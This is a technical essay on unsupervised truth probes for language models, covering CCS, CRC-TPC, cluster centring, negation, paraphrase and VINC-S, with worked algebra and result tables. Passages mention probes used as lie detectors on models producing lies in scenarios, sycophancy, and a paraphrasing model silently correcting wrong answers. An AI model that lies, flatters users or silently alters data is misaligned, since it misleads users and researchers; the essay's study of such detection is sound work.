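Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that language models often represent XORs of features as directions a linear probe can read, even when the XORs have no obvious use. Sam Marks found this so implausible that he ran experiments to disprove it, but the results convinced him that Shah was right (*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, 2024).

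Marks tested Llama-2-13B on 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on the model's activations at the final full stop. One probe had to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in the text. Probes for such XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks tried, even though there is no obvious reason for a model to compute them.

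He then centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does with the two halves of its pairs. Linear probes could no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but they could still recover the XOR of "not" and "Alice". Centring removes the direction for a feature but not the directions for its interactions, as the algebra implies.

The XOR was much less salient than the features it combined. The word "not" lay along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, while the XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. This is not reassuring for a CCS probe, because centring and the comparison of the two halves remove the strongest directions before the probe selects one. The remaining directions include truth, which in a contrast pair is also a combination of the answer word and the content of the question, as Shah pointed out in the discussion.

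Marks also suggests that interactions might explain some of CCS's original success. A film review containing "awesome" is probably positive, so a probe could predict whether a text is true by checking whether "awesome" and "positive" appear together. It would score well even if the model never represented the sentiment of the review as a whole.

Nobody in the discussion had a settled explanation for why models represent these combinations. One commenter proposed that features interfere with each other. A model may use some of the same components to carry two features, so it represents each slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect even a small difference if it is systematic. Another commenter suggested that the model computes many combinations early so that they are available if later layers need them. To test whether the XORs arise purely by chance, Marks shuffled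 the model's weights and repeated the experiment, and he concluded that they do not. But another commenter objected that a network with shuffled weights may lack the general-purpose representations that make many features readable in a trained model.

The extent of the phenomenon is also uncertain. One researcher tried to reproduce it on a different model by putting "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews. Probes detected the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but detected their XOR with at most 75%. Even 75% is weak evidence of an XOR, because a probe that detects whether at least one condition holds is right for three of the four combinations.

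A model can't represent every combination of many features. With 20 features there are 190 pairs to combine, but more than a million XORs if combinations of three or more count too. A mathematical argument in the same discussion, based on a theorem by Forster, implies that an activation must contain at least 2^(n/2) numbers for a linear probe to read all the XORs of n independent features. Llama-2-13B has 5,120 numbers per activation, which is enough for 24 features at most. Shah expects the stranger combinations to be too weak to matter in most cases. Marks said he would think better of CCS if Shah turned out to be right, because he thought rivals such as an imagined character's opinion might be manageable, but arbitrary combinations of features were hopeless.

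### How much the consistency loss adds

CRC-TPC learned the random word without a consistency loss, so the weakness it shares with CCS doesn't come from the loss. The two methods also have similar accuracy. Scott Emmons calculated that simpler methods based on the same contrast pairs achieved about 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy in the 2022 results.

Methods with similar average accuracy could still make different predictions, so Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer. Two methods that were each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. When the team repeated the standard sentiment, reading and topic tasks on different layers of Chinchilla, CRC-TPC and k-means performed as well as or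 better than CCS overall.

Farquhar's team goes slightly too far in concluding that the consistency condition does little. Two methods that both found truth would also agree more often than independent ones, since they would tend to fail on the same hard questions. The team also describes CRC-TPC as ignoring consistency entirely, but the variance formula shows that it rewards directions in which the two halves of a pair have opposite signs. Comparing the halves already builds in a form of consistency, and the extra loss seems to add little to that.

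There is more direct evidence that CCS can work without its probes being consistent. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the CCS loss on questions that the probes had not seen in training. It was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a useless probe that gives every text a score of 0.4:

0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2.

The probes often confidently scored "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, but their accuracy remained high because the prediction depends only on which answer scores higher. For example, scores of 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.85 for "No" are badly inconsistent, but the prediction is still "Yes" because the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.85 is 0.55, which is above 0.5.

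### Twenty directions or one feature?

Roger also checked whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained a series of probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the model on which CCS had done best among those in the 2022 averages, accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and had declined only slightly even after 20 probes. Roger took this to mean that there are many truth-like features, and that picking out the model's beliefs among them might be hard.

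One of the developers of CCS replied that the probes might all be sorting the texts in the same way. If every true text lay at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate would separate them perfectly and the coordinate axes would all be at right angles, but there would be only one distinction to find. A probe finds a different feature, in the sense that matters here, only if it gives different answers, as the Banana probe does.

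Another of Roger's experiments fits this reading. When he removed the single direction between the average activation of the true texts and that of the false texts, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance. Commenters pointed out that the same thing happens with simple artificial data, so the result may have more to do with linear algebra than with language models. Still, it gives little reason to think that the 20 probes track 20 different properties.

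Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, after the usual choice of the better sign. CCS scored well above this, but 75% is a fairer baseline for those datasets than 50%. If the distinction between true and false dominates the activations, even a random direction will often pick up some of it.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each. This makes it less likely that CCS relies mainly on clues specific to one task, such as "awesome" in a film review, although a single probe could combine several such clues. Roger concluded that the method finds some property the datasets share, but did not settle whether that property is what the model believes.

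### Centring within clusters

If salient interactions mislead the probe, one remedy is to remove them before training. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* does this by centring each cluster of pairs separately, which requires no labels or advance knowledge of the interactions.

To form the clusters, it averages the two activations in each pair. In the notation used above, this gives

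½[(a + bs + cτ + ds) + (−a + bs − cτ − ds)] = bs.

The average reflects the random word but not the answer or whether the text is true. An algorithm that groups similar averages should therefore put the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another.

Within the "Banana" cluster, s is always +1, so centring removes the interaction along with the answer word. If the cluster has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the difference between the halves is 2cτ.

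The paper repeats the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, an openly available model, using pairs of words drawn from a large vocabulary. It reports the percentage of reviews classified correctly, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Ordinary centring | Centring within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 |
| CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 |
| Supervised probe | 94 | – |

The ordinary scores show that in Mistral-7B, too, the probe can pick out a random word instead of the truth. Clustering improves the scores by a large margin, and it usually helped on the five other models in the paper too. The test data had only ordinary centring, so it still contained the interaction, and the improved probes must have learned to ignore it.

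Clustering could also remove information about truth. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. According to the paper, this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. The assumption could fail for film reviews. A glowing review remains glowing whether "positive" or "negative" follows it, so both halves of the pair may contain an extra term eτ for the review's sentiment. The pair's average is then bs + eτ. If e is large, the algorithm may group the reviews by sentiment, making τ constant within each cluster. Centring would then remove cτ completely, and no probe could recover it from the differences.

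A partial split also makes the truth direction less conspicuous. In a cluster where 90% of the reviews are positive, τ has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If c has a length of 1, the variance of the differences along the truth direction falls from 4 to 1.44. The probe could then pick a feature that would otherwise have been too weak.

Small clusters are risky for the same reason. The paper allows clusters of as few as five pairs, and five randomly chosen reviews from a balanced dataset have a 1 in 16 chance of all being positive or all negative. Small clusters are more likely when the data has several distracting features. Ten independent features with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 reviews would average about one review per combination, and centring a cluster that contains a single review reduces it to zero.

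### Newer tests with stronger rivals

Work in 2025 and 2026 found that the problem extends beyond CCS and beyond random words. Wen and colleagues tested their own label-free method, Internal Coherence Maximization, on a task designed to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. As they expected, the method did no better than random guessing, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. Without labels, a search can recover only a distinction that the model already associates with the task.

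Canavan and colleagues examined the opposite case, where the researcher wants the truth but the data contain something more conspicuous. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and altered a randomly chosen solution in each pair. The methods they tested included CCS, a version of CRC-TPC, several kinds of prompting, and a probe trained on labelled statements from an easier task. On Llama 3.1 8B, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt stated that a character agreed with the chosen solution. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

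Another experiment used data that already contained two competing features. LIAR is a collection of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt was about political leaning, and almost every method's answers still did when the prompt was about factual correctness.

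Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content. The exception was a prompting method in which the model labels some examples, sees those labeled examples in its next prompt, and repeats.

The team explains these results by salience, but mostly infers which feature is more salient from what the methods found. Measuring salience separately would strengthen the explanation. For probes, one could use labelled test data to compare how much of the variation in the pair differences each feature accounts for, as in the algebra above for c and d.

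The only methods that followed factual correctness on LIAR were ensembles of principal components. They combine the first 128 or 256 components, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easier labelled task. Combining components makes sense if truth is present but ranks below the top component, as Schouten and Bloem found on some datasets. However, no method in the study performed reliably when a strong rival feature was present. The team also tried centring within clusters on part of the data, and judged that it did not change this conclusion.

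## Negation

CCS needs a transformation that makes every true text false and every false text true. Researchers use "negation" for at least four operations, not all of which do this. In logic, two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. They are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false.

| Operation | Example | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answer word | "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" | Contradictories |
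| Inserting "not" | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" | Contradictories |
| Using an antonym | "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" | Contraries, since the soup may be lukewarm |
| Offering another option | "Lyon is in Spain" and "Lyon is in Japan" | Contraries, since Lyon is in France |

Inserting "not" into a sentence doesn't always produce its contradictory. "Some birds can fly" and "Some birds cannot fly" are both true. "All the students did not pass" can mean that none of them passed, which is a contrary of "All the students passed", or that at least one failed, which is its contradictory. Putting "It is not the case that" before "all the students passed" removes the ambiguity, but people rarely write that way.

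Researchers can sometimes choose their data so that contraries behave like contradictories. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) pairs "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" for numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. It leaves out cases where x equals y, because both statements would be false.

Multiple-choice questions are harder to fix. Four options make six pairs, three of which don't contain the right answer. A researcher must know the right answer to include it in every pair, but CCS is meant to work without that knowledge.

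### When both halves are false

Suppose a contrast pair contains two false statements. A perfect truth probe scores both 0, which gives a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1. Scoring both 0.5 gives a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25. The total loss is zero only when one statement scores 0 and the other scores 1, so training rewards the probe for confidently calling a false statement true.

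Half of the pairs drawn at random from four-option questions contain two false statements. A perfect truth probe therefore has an average loss of 0.5, twice that of a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text.

It is better to score all four answers together and require the scores to add up to one, as long as the list always includes exactly one right answer. Since contraries can't both be true, another option is to penalise only scores that add up to more than one. However, this brings back a trivial solution, because a probe that scores every text 0 would satisfy both that condition and the original confidence loss.

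### Statements that are neither true nor false

Contradictories cause similar trouble when the model is unsure of the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that scores a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4. These scores are consistent, but their confidence loss is 0.16. Changing them to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.0001, however uncertain the model is. At best, then, the scores show which answer the model favours, not its degree of belief.

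Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third category besides true and false. They count a statement as true for a model if its probability given the model's knowledge is above some threshold, and as false if the probability of its negation is above a threshold. They label a statement "neither" if it meets neither condition.

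The third category, "neither", includes both statements whose truth the model doesn't know and statements that have no truth value. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it counts as "neither" for a model that never encountered Bissau in training. Such a model can still satisfy negation consistency by giving the statement and its negation 0.5 each, since the two add up to one. A missing truth value breaks this consistency. For someone who has never smoked, both "Yes" and "No" are wrong answers to "Have you stopped smoking?", so a truth probe should arguably score both 0.

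Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the third category with affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some contained names generated from letter patterns in real words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the models were unlikely to have learned anything about them. They used 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three common kinds of supervised true-or-false probe often confidently classified the statements with invented names as true or false, even though each probe had a way to abstain. They did not test CCS, but its confidence loss rewards this behaviour.

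Their own probe combines three classifiers, which detect true, false and "neither" statements, and it examines every token instead of only the last. It was more accurate and generalized better to new topics. They found that its directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically.

The angle between the classifiers for true and false statements doesn't by itself show whether truth and falsehood are opposites, because each classifier separates one class from both of the others. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1). Truth and falsehood are exact opposites here, but the direction that separates true statements from the rest by the widest margin is (1, −1), and the one for false statements is (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles because each classifier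 also has to separate its class from the "neither" statements.

### From affirmative to negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes that work on ordinary sentences still work when the sentences contain "not". They studied LLaMA-30B, a model from early 2023 with 60 layers, and ran separate experiments on supervised probes and on CCS.

The supervised probes were small neural networks of the kind Azaria and Mitchell had used. The researchers trained them on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, holding back one subject for testing. They then tested the probes on negated versions of the held-back statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

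In a second round, the training data also included the affirmative statements on the test subject and negated statements on another subject. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with the second round in the last column.

| Test subject | Layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Scientific facts | 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
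| Scientific facts | 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Companies | 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies | 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six probes did worse than guessing on negated statements in the first round. A probe that ignored "not" and judged the rest of the sentence with 82% accuracy would be right on only 18% of the negations. The probes' scores on scientific facts, 37% to 41%, lie between 18% and chance, so their judgments were only partly reversed.

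For the CCS experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann paired each statement with its negation instead of adding "Yes" and "No". They used the same two subjects and centred the two halves of the pairs separately, as Burns and colleagues had done.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
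| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses were very low, but accuracy was close to 50%, the lowest CCS can score. In layers 56 and 60, the probe was evidently detecting "not". It gave nearly every affirmative sentence a score close to 1 and nearly every negated one a score close to 0, although only about half of each were true. In layer 52, it found some other feature that tracked truth no better.

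These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which makes them a poor test of the linear version of CCS. Centring largely stops a linear probe from detecting "not", but a neural network can use differences that centring leaves in place, such as how the activations spread around their average. However, accuracy was also between 50% and 57% in the other set-ups the researchers tried.

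Levinstein and Herrmann support their general case against CCS with the property "true and commonly believed". For any statement x, the probability that x has this property and the probability that x is false or not commonly believed add up to one.

The equation is correct, but a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" in both halves of a pair would not satisfy it. For example, it is a surprising truth that Earth has more trees than the Milky Way has stars. The statement is not commonly believed and its negation is not true, so both would score 0. To be consistent, the probe would have to detect "true and commonly believed" in one half and "true or not commonly believed to be false" in the other. The word "not" could help it tell the halves apart. A probe for popular belief alone can satisfy the equation by detecting the same property in both halves.

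### Statements and their opposites in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark had more success with simple statements about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and usually took activations from the middle layers at the full stop.

Their data show why negated sentences are a useful test. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and probable, so a probe that classifies it correctly could be detecting probability instead of truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative city statements but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country because the two names often occur together.

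Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations to see which axis separates true statements from false ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axes for affirmative and negated city statements pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles around layer 12, and lined up in later layers. The axes for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also pointed in opposite directions in this model, but they lined up in the 70-billion-parameter one.

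They explain this with two features. One corresponds to truth in both datasets, and the other, which might be "these two names go together", corresponds to truth for affirmative statements and to falsehood for negated ones. The axes align if the first feature is more salient, point in opposite directions if the second is more salient, and can be at right angles if both are salient.

The explanation predicts that training on statements together with their opposites should produce better probes, because the second feature no longer helps. Adding negated city statements to the training data did improve average accuracy on other datasets, mostly on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though neither dataset contains "not" and both look very different from the test data.

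CCS, trained on the same pairs without labels, performed about as well as the supervised probes on the two larger models. When trained on the number comparisons, every type of probe tested, including CCS, was over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. So pairing sentences with their opposites doesn't always cause the failure seen on LLaMA-30B. The two teams used different models, layers, tokens and data, and nobody has determined which difference matters most.

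Marks and Tegmark also added each probe's direction to the model's activations while it read false Spanish translations, to see whether the model would then call them true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats the false statements like true ones. For Llama-2-13B and a probe based on the difference between the average true and the average false activation, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, although the probe became more accurate. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this result.

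### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, a paper from 2024, turned the idea of two features into a formula. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let m be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then the activation is approximately

μ + tG + tmP,

where μ is the average activation for the topic. G is the general truth direction. P is a second direction whose sign depends on polarity, which is whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The product tm is +1 for true affirmative sentences and false negated ones, so P indicates whether the sentence would be true without its "not".

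Truth moves the activation along G + P in affirmative sentences and along G − P in negated ones. The example below assumes that G and P are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2, and leaves out μ. The first probe uses the difference between the average true and false activations of affirmative sentences, and the second uses the same difference for affirmative and negated sentences combined.

| Sentence | Truth | Position (along G, along P) | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
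|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe separates the affirmative sentences perfectly but gets both negated ones wrong. In general, its score for a true negated sentence is |G|² − |P|². The probe therefore classifies negated sentences correctly if G is longer than P, reverses truth and falsehood if P is longer, and can't distinguish true from false if G and P have equal length.

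Mixed training works because P cancels out. The true sentences average ½[(G + P) + (G − P)] = G and the false ones average −G, so the difference between the two averages lies along G alone.

This requires roughly equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. With nine affirmative sentences for every negated one, the average true activation is G + 0.8P, and the probe in the example would score a true negated sentence 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.2, which is still wrong. A similar imbalance may explain why extra training helped so little on LLaMA-30B. When the test subject was scientific facts, the expanded training set had about 16,000 affirmative statements but only 550 negated ones. (The probes there were neural networks, so this algebra applies only loosely.)

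Contrast pairs made with "not" cancel P without labels. If the affirmative half is at tG + tP, its negation has the opposite truth value and the opposite polarity, so it is at −tG + tP. Subtracting the negation from the affirmative leaves 2tG, plus the part of the effect of "not" that centring can't remove.

Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Their classifier learns the general direction from simple affirmative and negated statements. An early abstract reports 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on lies in realistic situations. Their conference slides give 93.8% for the realistic lies, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. That test used 52 scenarios in which the model produces the lies. In one version of the comparison on these scenarios, CCS reached only 73%, but with a spread of 12 points between runs.

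The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B each one explains. In layer 7, P explained about 38% and G about 9%. In layer 12, where Bürger's team had worked, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, G became dominant as P's share fell.

If G and P are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the axes G + P and G − P is (|G|² − |P|²)/(|G|² + |P|²). Substituting the explained variation for the squared lengths gives about −0.6 for layer 7 and 0 for layer 12, and the value approaches 1 as P shrinks. The axes therefore start roughly opposite, pass through a right angle and then line up, as they did in Llama-2-13B.

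The 2026 paper concludes that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth directions. Probing later layers may therefore help in some models, but not in all of them, since the probes on LLaMA-30B failed in the last nine layers.

G may also be less general than its name suggests. In the experiments, it keeps its sign when a sentence gains a "not" and across several topics and sentence forms, but it could still flip with some property that nobody has varied. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and that probes trained on sycophancy failed to detect factual truth. Yet training on all the paper's domains together produced a direction that worked across them. A probe's failure on a new kind of statement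 is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general truth direction, because the training data may have allowed the probe to learn a narrower one.

### Harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to claims about social groups and other sensitive subjects. Each pair in their data has a safe statement and a harmful one. In some pairs the two statements differ only by "not", and in others they are independent sentences, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead".

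The method, Polarity-Aware CCS, adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which makes four texts per pair. It trains an ordinary CCS probe on the "Yes" and "No" versions, then checks whether the scores for the safe statement fit those for the harmful one. Call the scores a and b for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and c and d for the harmful statement with "Yes" and "No". The two metrics are

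- Polar Consistency = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b),
- Contradiction Index = ac + bd.

Polar Consistency compares the probe's score for accepting one statement with its score for rejecting the other. It is near zero when those scores match, and negative when the probe scores the safe statement higher with one answer word and the harmful statement higher with the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first two rows of the table are simulated examples from the paper, and the last two apply its formulas to other cases.

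| Case | a | b | c | d | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rejects both | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Good values on these metrics show that the probe treats the safe and harmful statements as opposites, but they show little about which one it treats as true. This follows from the symmetry of CCS. Replacing every score s with 1 − s leaves Polar Consistency unchanged, and also the Contradiction Index if each statement's "Yes" and "No" scores add up to one.

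The last row shows the effect of contraries. According to the paper, its independently written pairs are not strict negations, so both statements in a pair can be false. A probe that correctly rejected both would look severely contradictory. Such pairs can distort the metrics but not the training, because the CCS loss compares only "Yes" with "No" for the same statement.

The team tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Counting both the "not" dataset and the mixed one, CCS separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in the models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6% of layers in the smaller models. Models further trained on instructions or on detecting harmful text generally scored better on all measures.

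As a control, the researchers replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so "Dolphins are not birds" would become "Dolphins are ttt birds". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching between the "not" dataset and the mixed one changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The averages include only layers with at least 62.5% accuracy.

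The control, which replaces "not" with "ttt", makes it unlikely that the probe just detects an extra word. Detecting "not" would have helped little anyway, since it appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. However, "ttt" both removes the negation and makes the sentence strange, and either change could disturb the scores. Replacing "not" with an ordinary word that doesn't affect the truth value, such as "indeed", would separate the two effects.

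Even a perfect result on these data would be weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as a model's internal estimate of what is true, but inserting "not" also changes whether a claim is insulting, socially acceptable or likely to please a reader. In most of the pairs, the safe statement is also the one that educated people would call true, so a probe for any of these properties could achieve the same accuracy and the same values on both metrics. Some of the claims are also value judgements, which may have no truth value.

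Testing whether a probe detects truth or harmfulness would require true but unpleasant statements, such as "Slavery was legal in parts of the United States in 1800", and false but inoffensive ones, such as "No country has ever denied women the vote". A truth probe should accept the first and reject the second, whereas a probe for pleasant or acceptable claims would tend to do the reverse.

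## Paraphrase

A paraphrase changes a statement's words but keeps its truth value, unlike negation, which reverses the truth value and leaves most of the words in place. A probe that has to give a statement and its paraphrase the same score can't rely on features of the wording, which otherwise often mislead probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, text probability and style among the features that earlier lie-detection probes had learned by mistake.

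### Same truth conditions, different words

A paraphrase rewords a sentence without changing its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. The two sentences therefore have the same truth value whatever the facts are, so a researcher can rely on the match without labels.

Many ordinary rewordings fail this test.

| Original | Rewording | When they differ |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug cures malaria" | "The drug may cure malaria" | The drug looks promising but doesn't work |
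| "Only nurses work at night" | "Nurses work only at night" | Nurses work day and night, and nobody else works at night |
| "Ana has stopped smoking" | "Ana doesn't smoke" | Ana has never smoked |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | "Australia's capital is Canberra" | Always, and in reality only the second is true |

The first rewording adds a hedge, which weakens the claim. A true statement stays true when hedged, but a false one can become true. The hedged statement is therefore at least as likely to be true as the original, whereas adding a claim with "and" makes a statement at most as likely to be true. A researcher could still use hedging by requiring that the probe's score not fall. Requiring equal scores would penalise a probe for correctly raising its score when a hedge makes a false statement true.

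In the second row, "only" applies to a different part of the sentence. Moving "only", "not" or "all" often changes the meaning in this way, even when nearly every word stays the same.

The third rewording drops the presupposition, or background assumption, that Ana used to smoke. If she never did, "Has Ana stopped smoking?" has no right answer but "Does Ana smoke?" has exactly one, so the rewording changes whether "Yes" and "No" form a proper contrast pair.

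The last row shows a mistake language models make when writing paraphrases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite medical exam questions, each paired with a right or a wrong answer. Unless the prompt included an example of a wrong answer left wrong, the model silently corrected the wrong answers. These corrections all turn false statements into true ones, so they don't average out in a larger dataset.

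Checking the paraphrases automatically is also difficult. Mishra and his co-authors had two other models judge whether the rewritten wrong answers kept their factual content. Of 300 rewritten answers, GPT-5 Nano rated 120 below a strict threshold, but Grok 4.3 rated only one below it.

A paraphrasing model also has its own style. If one model writes all the paraphrases, a feature that detects its style has the same value for all of them, so requiring the probe to give consistent answers across paraphrases can't rule that feature out. The problem is worse if the style depends on whether the claim is true, for example because the model phrases false claims more cautiously. Using a second paraphrasing model is a useful check.

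It also helps to reword only the question and attach "Yes" and "No" afterwards. If the rewording accidentally changes the meaning, the two halves of the new pair usually still contradict each other, so the only error is treating the new question as equivalent to the original.

### How VINC-S uses paraphrases

In spring 2023, a team from the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere developed a method that adds paraphrases to CRC-TPC. They called it VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

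The derivation begins with the variance that CRC-TPC maximises. If X and Y are again the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction, this is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is negative when one position tends to rise as the other falls, so subtracting it rewards negation consistency. EleutherAI's team took this as a justification for CRC-TPC, which had seemed to lack one.

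VINC-S replaces each question with a cluster of k paraphrases. Every paraphrase has a "Yes" version and a "No" version, and the method averages the activations of each kind to get two centroids per question. It then scores a direction by four terms:

- **Variance** is the variance of the "Yes" centroids along the direction plus that of the "No" centroids. It rewards confidence, because a high value means that the questions are far apart.
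- **Negation** is minus twice the covariance between the "Yes" and "No" centroids.
- **Invariance** is minus the average variance within the clusters, again added up over the "Yes" and "No" versions. It is zero if every paraphrase of a question gets the same score, and negative otherwise.
- **Supervision** is the variance between two points, the average activation of true examples and that of false ones. It requires labels and is largest along the line between the two averages.

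The first two terms are the CRC-TPC objective applied to centroids. Each term has a weight, and setting that weight to zero removes the term. Using only the supervision term gives the difference-in-means probe, while equal weights on variance and negation give CRC.

To find the best direction, write it as a vector w of length 1. Each term has the form wᵀMw, where M is a symmetric matrix computed from the activations, so the weighted sum is wᵀAw for a single matrix A. Maximising wᵀAw under the condition wᵀw = 1 means setting the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero. This gives

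2Aw − 2λw = 0, or Aw = λw.

The solutions are the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A stretches or shrinks without turning. At each solution the objective is wᵀAw = λwᵀw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ. "Largest" here means most positive, because A contains negative terms and the eigenvalue furthest from zero may belong to the worst direction.

Solving for the eigenvector avoids the random starts that make CCS results vary from run to run. As with CRC-TPC, the team still needed labelled examples to determine which end of the direction meant "true".

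### A worked example

Suppose the features have directions at right angles to each other, and each feature takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. Each question has several wordings, half with a certain wording feature and half without. The three unsupervised terms each have a weight of 1, and the supervision term is off. The last column shows the score if each question appears in one randomly chosen wording, as in CRC-TPC.

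| Feature | Variance | Negation | Invariance | Total | One wording each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Wording combined with the answer | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Topic combined with the answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Truth has a variance of 1 among both the "Yes" centroids and the "No" centroids. Its values in the two sets always have opposite signs, so their covariance is −1 and the negation term is 2. Rewording doesn't affect truth, so the invariance term is zero. Topic differs only in that its values have the same sign in both sets, which makes the negation term −2.

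Wording varies only within clusters. Averaging over the paraphrases cancels it in the centroids, leaving nothing but the invariance penalty.

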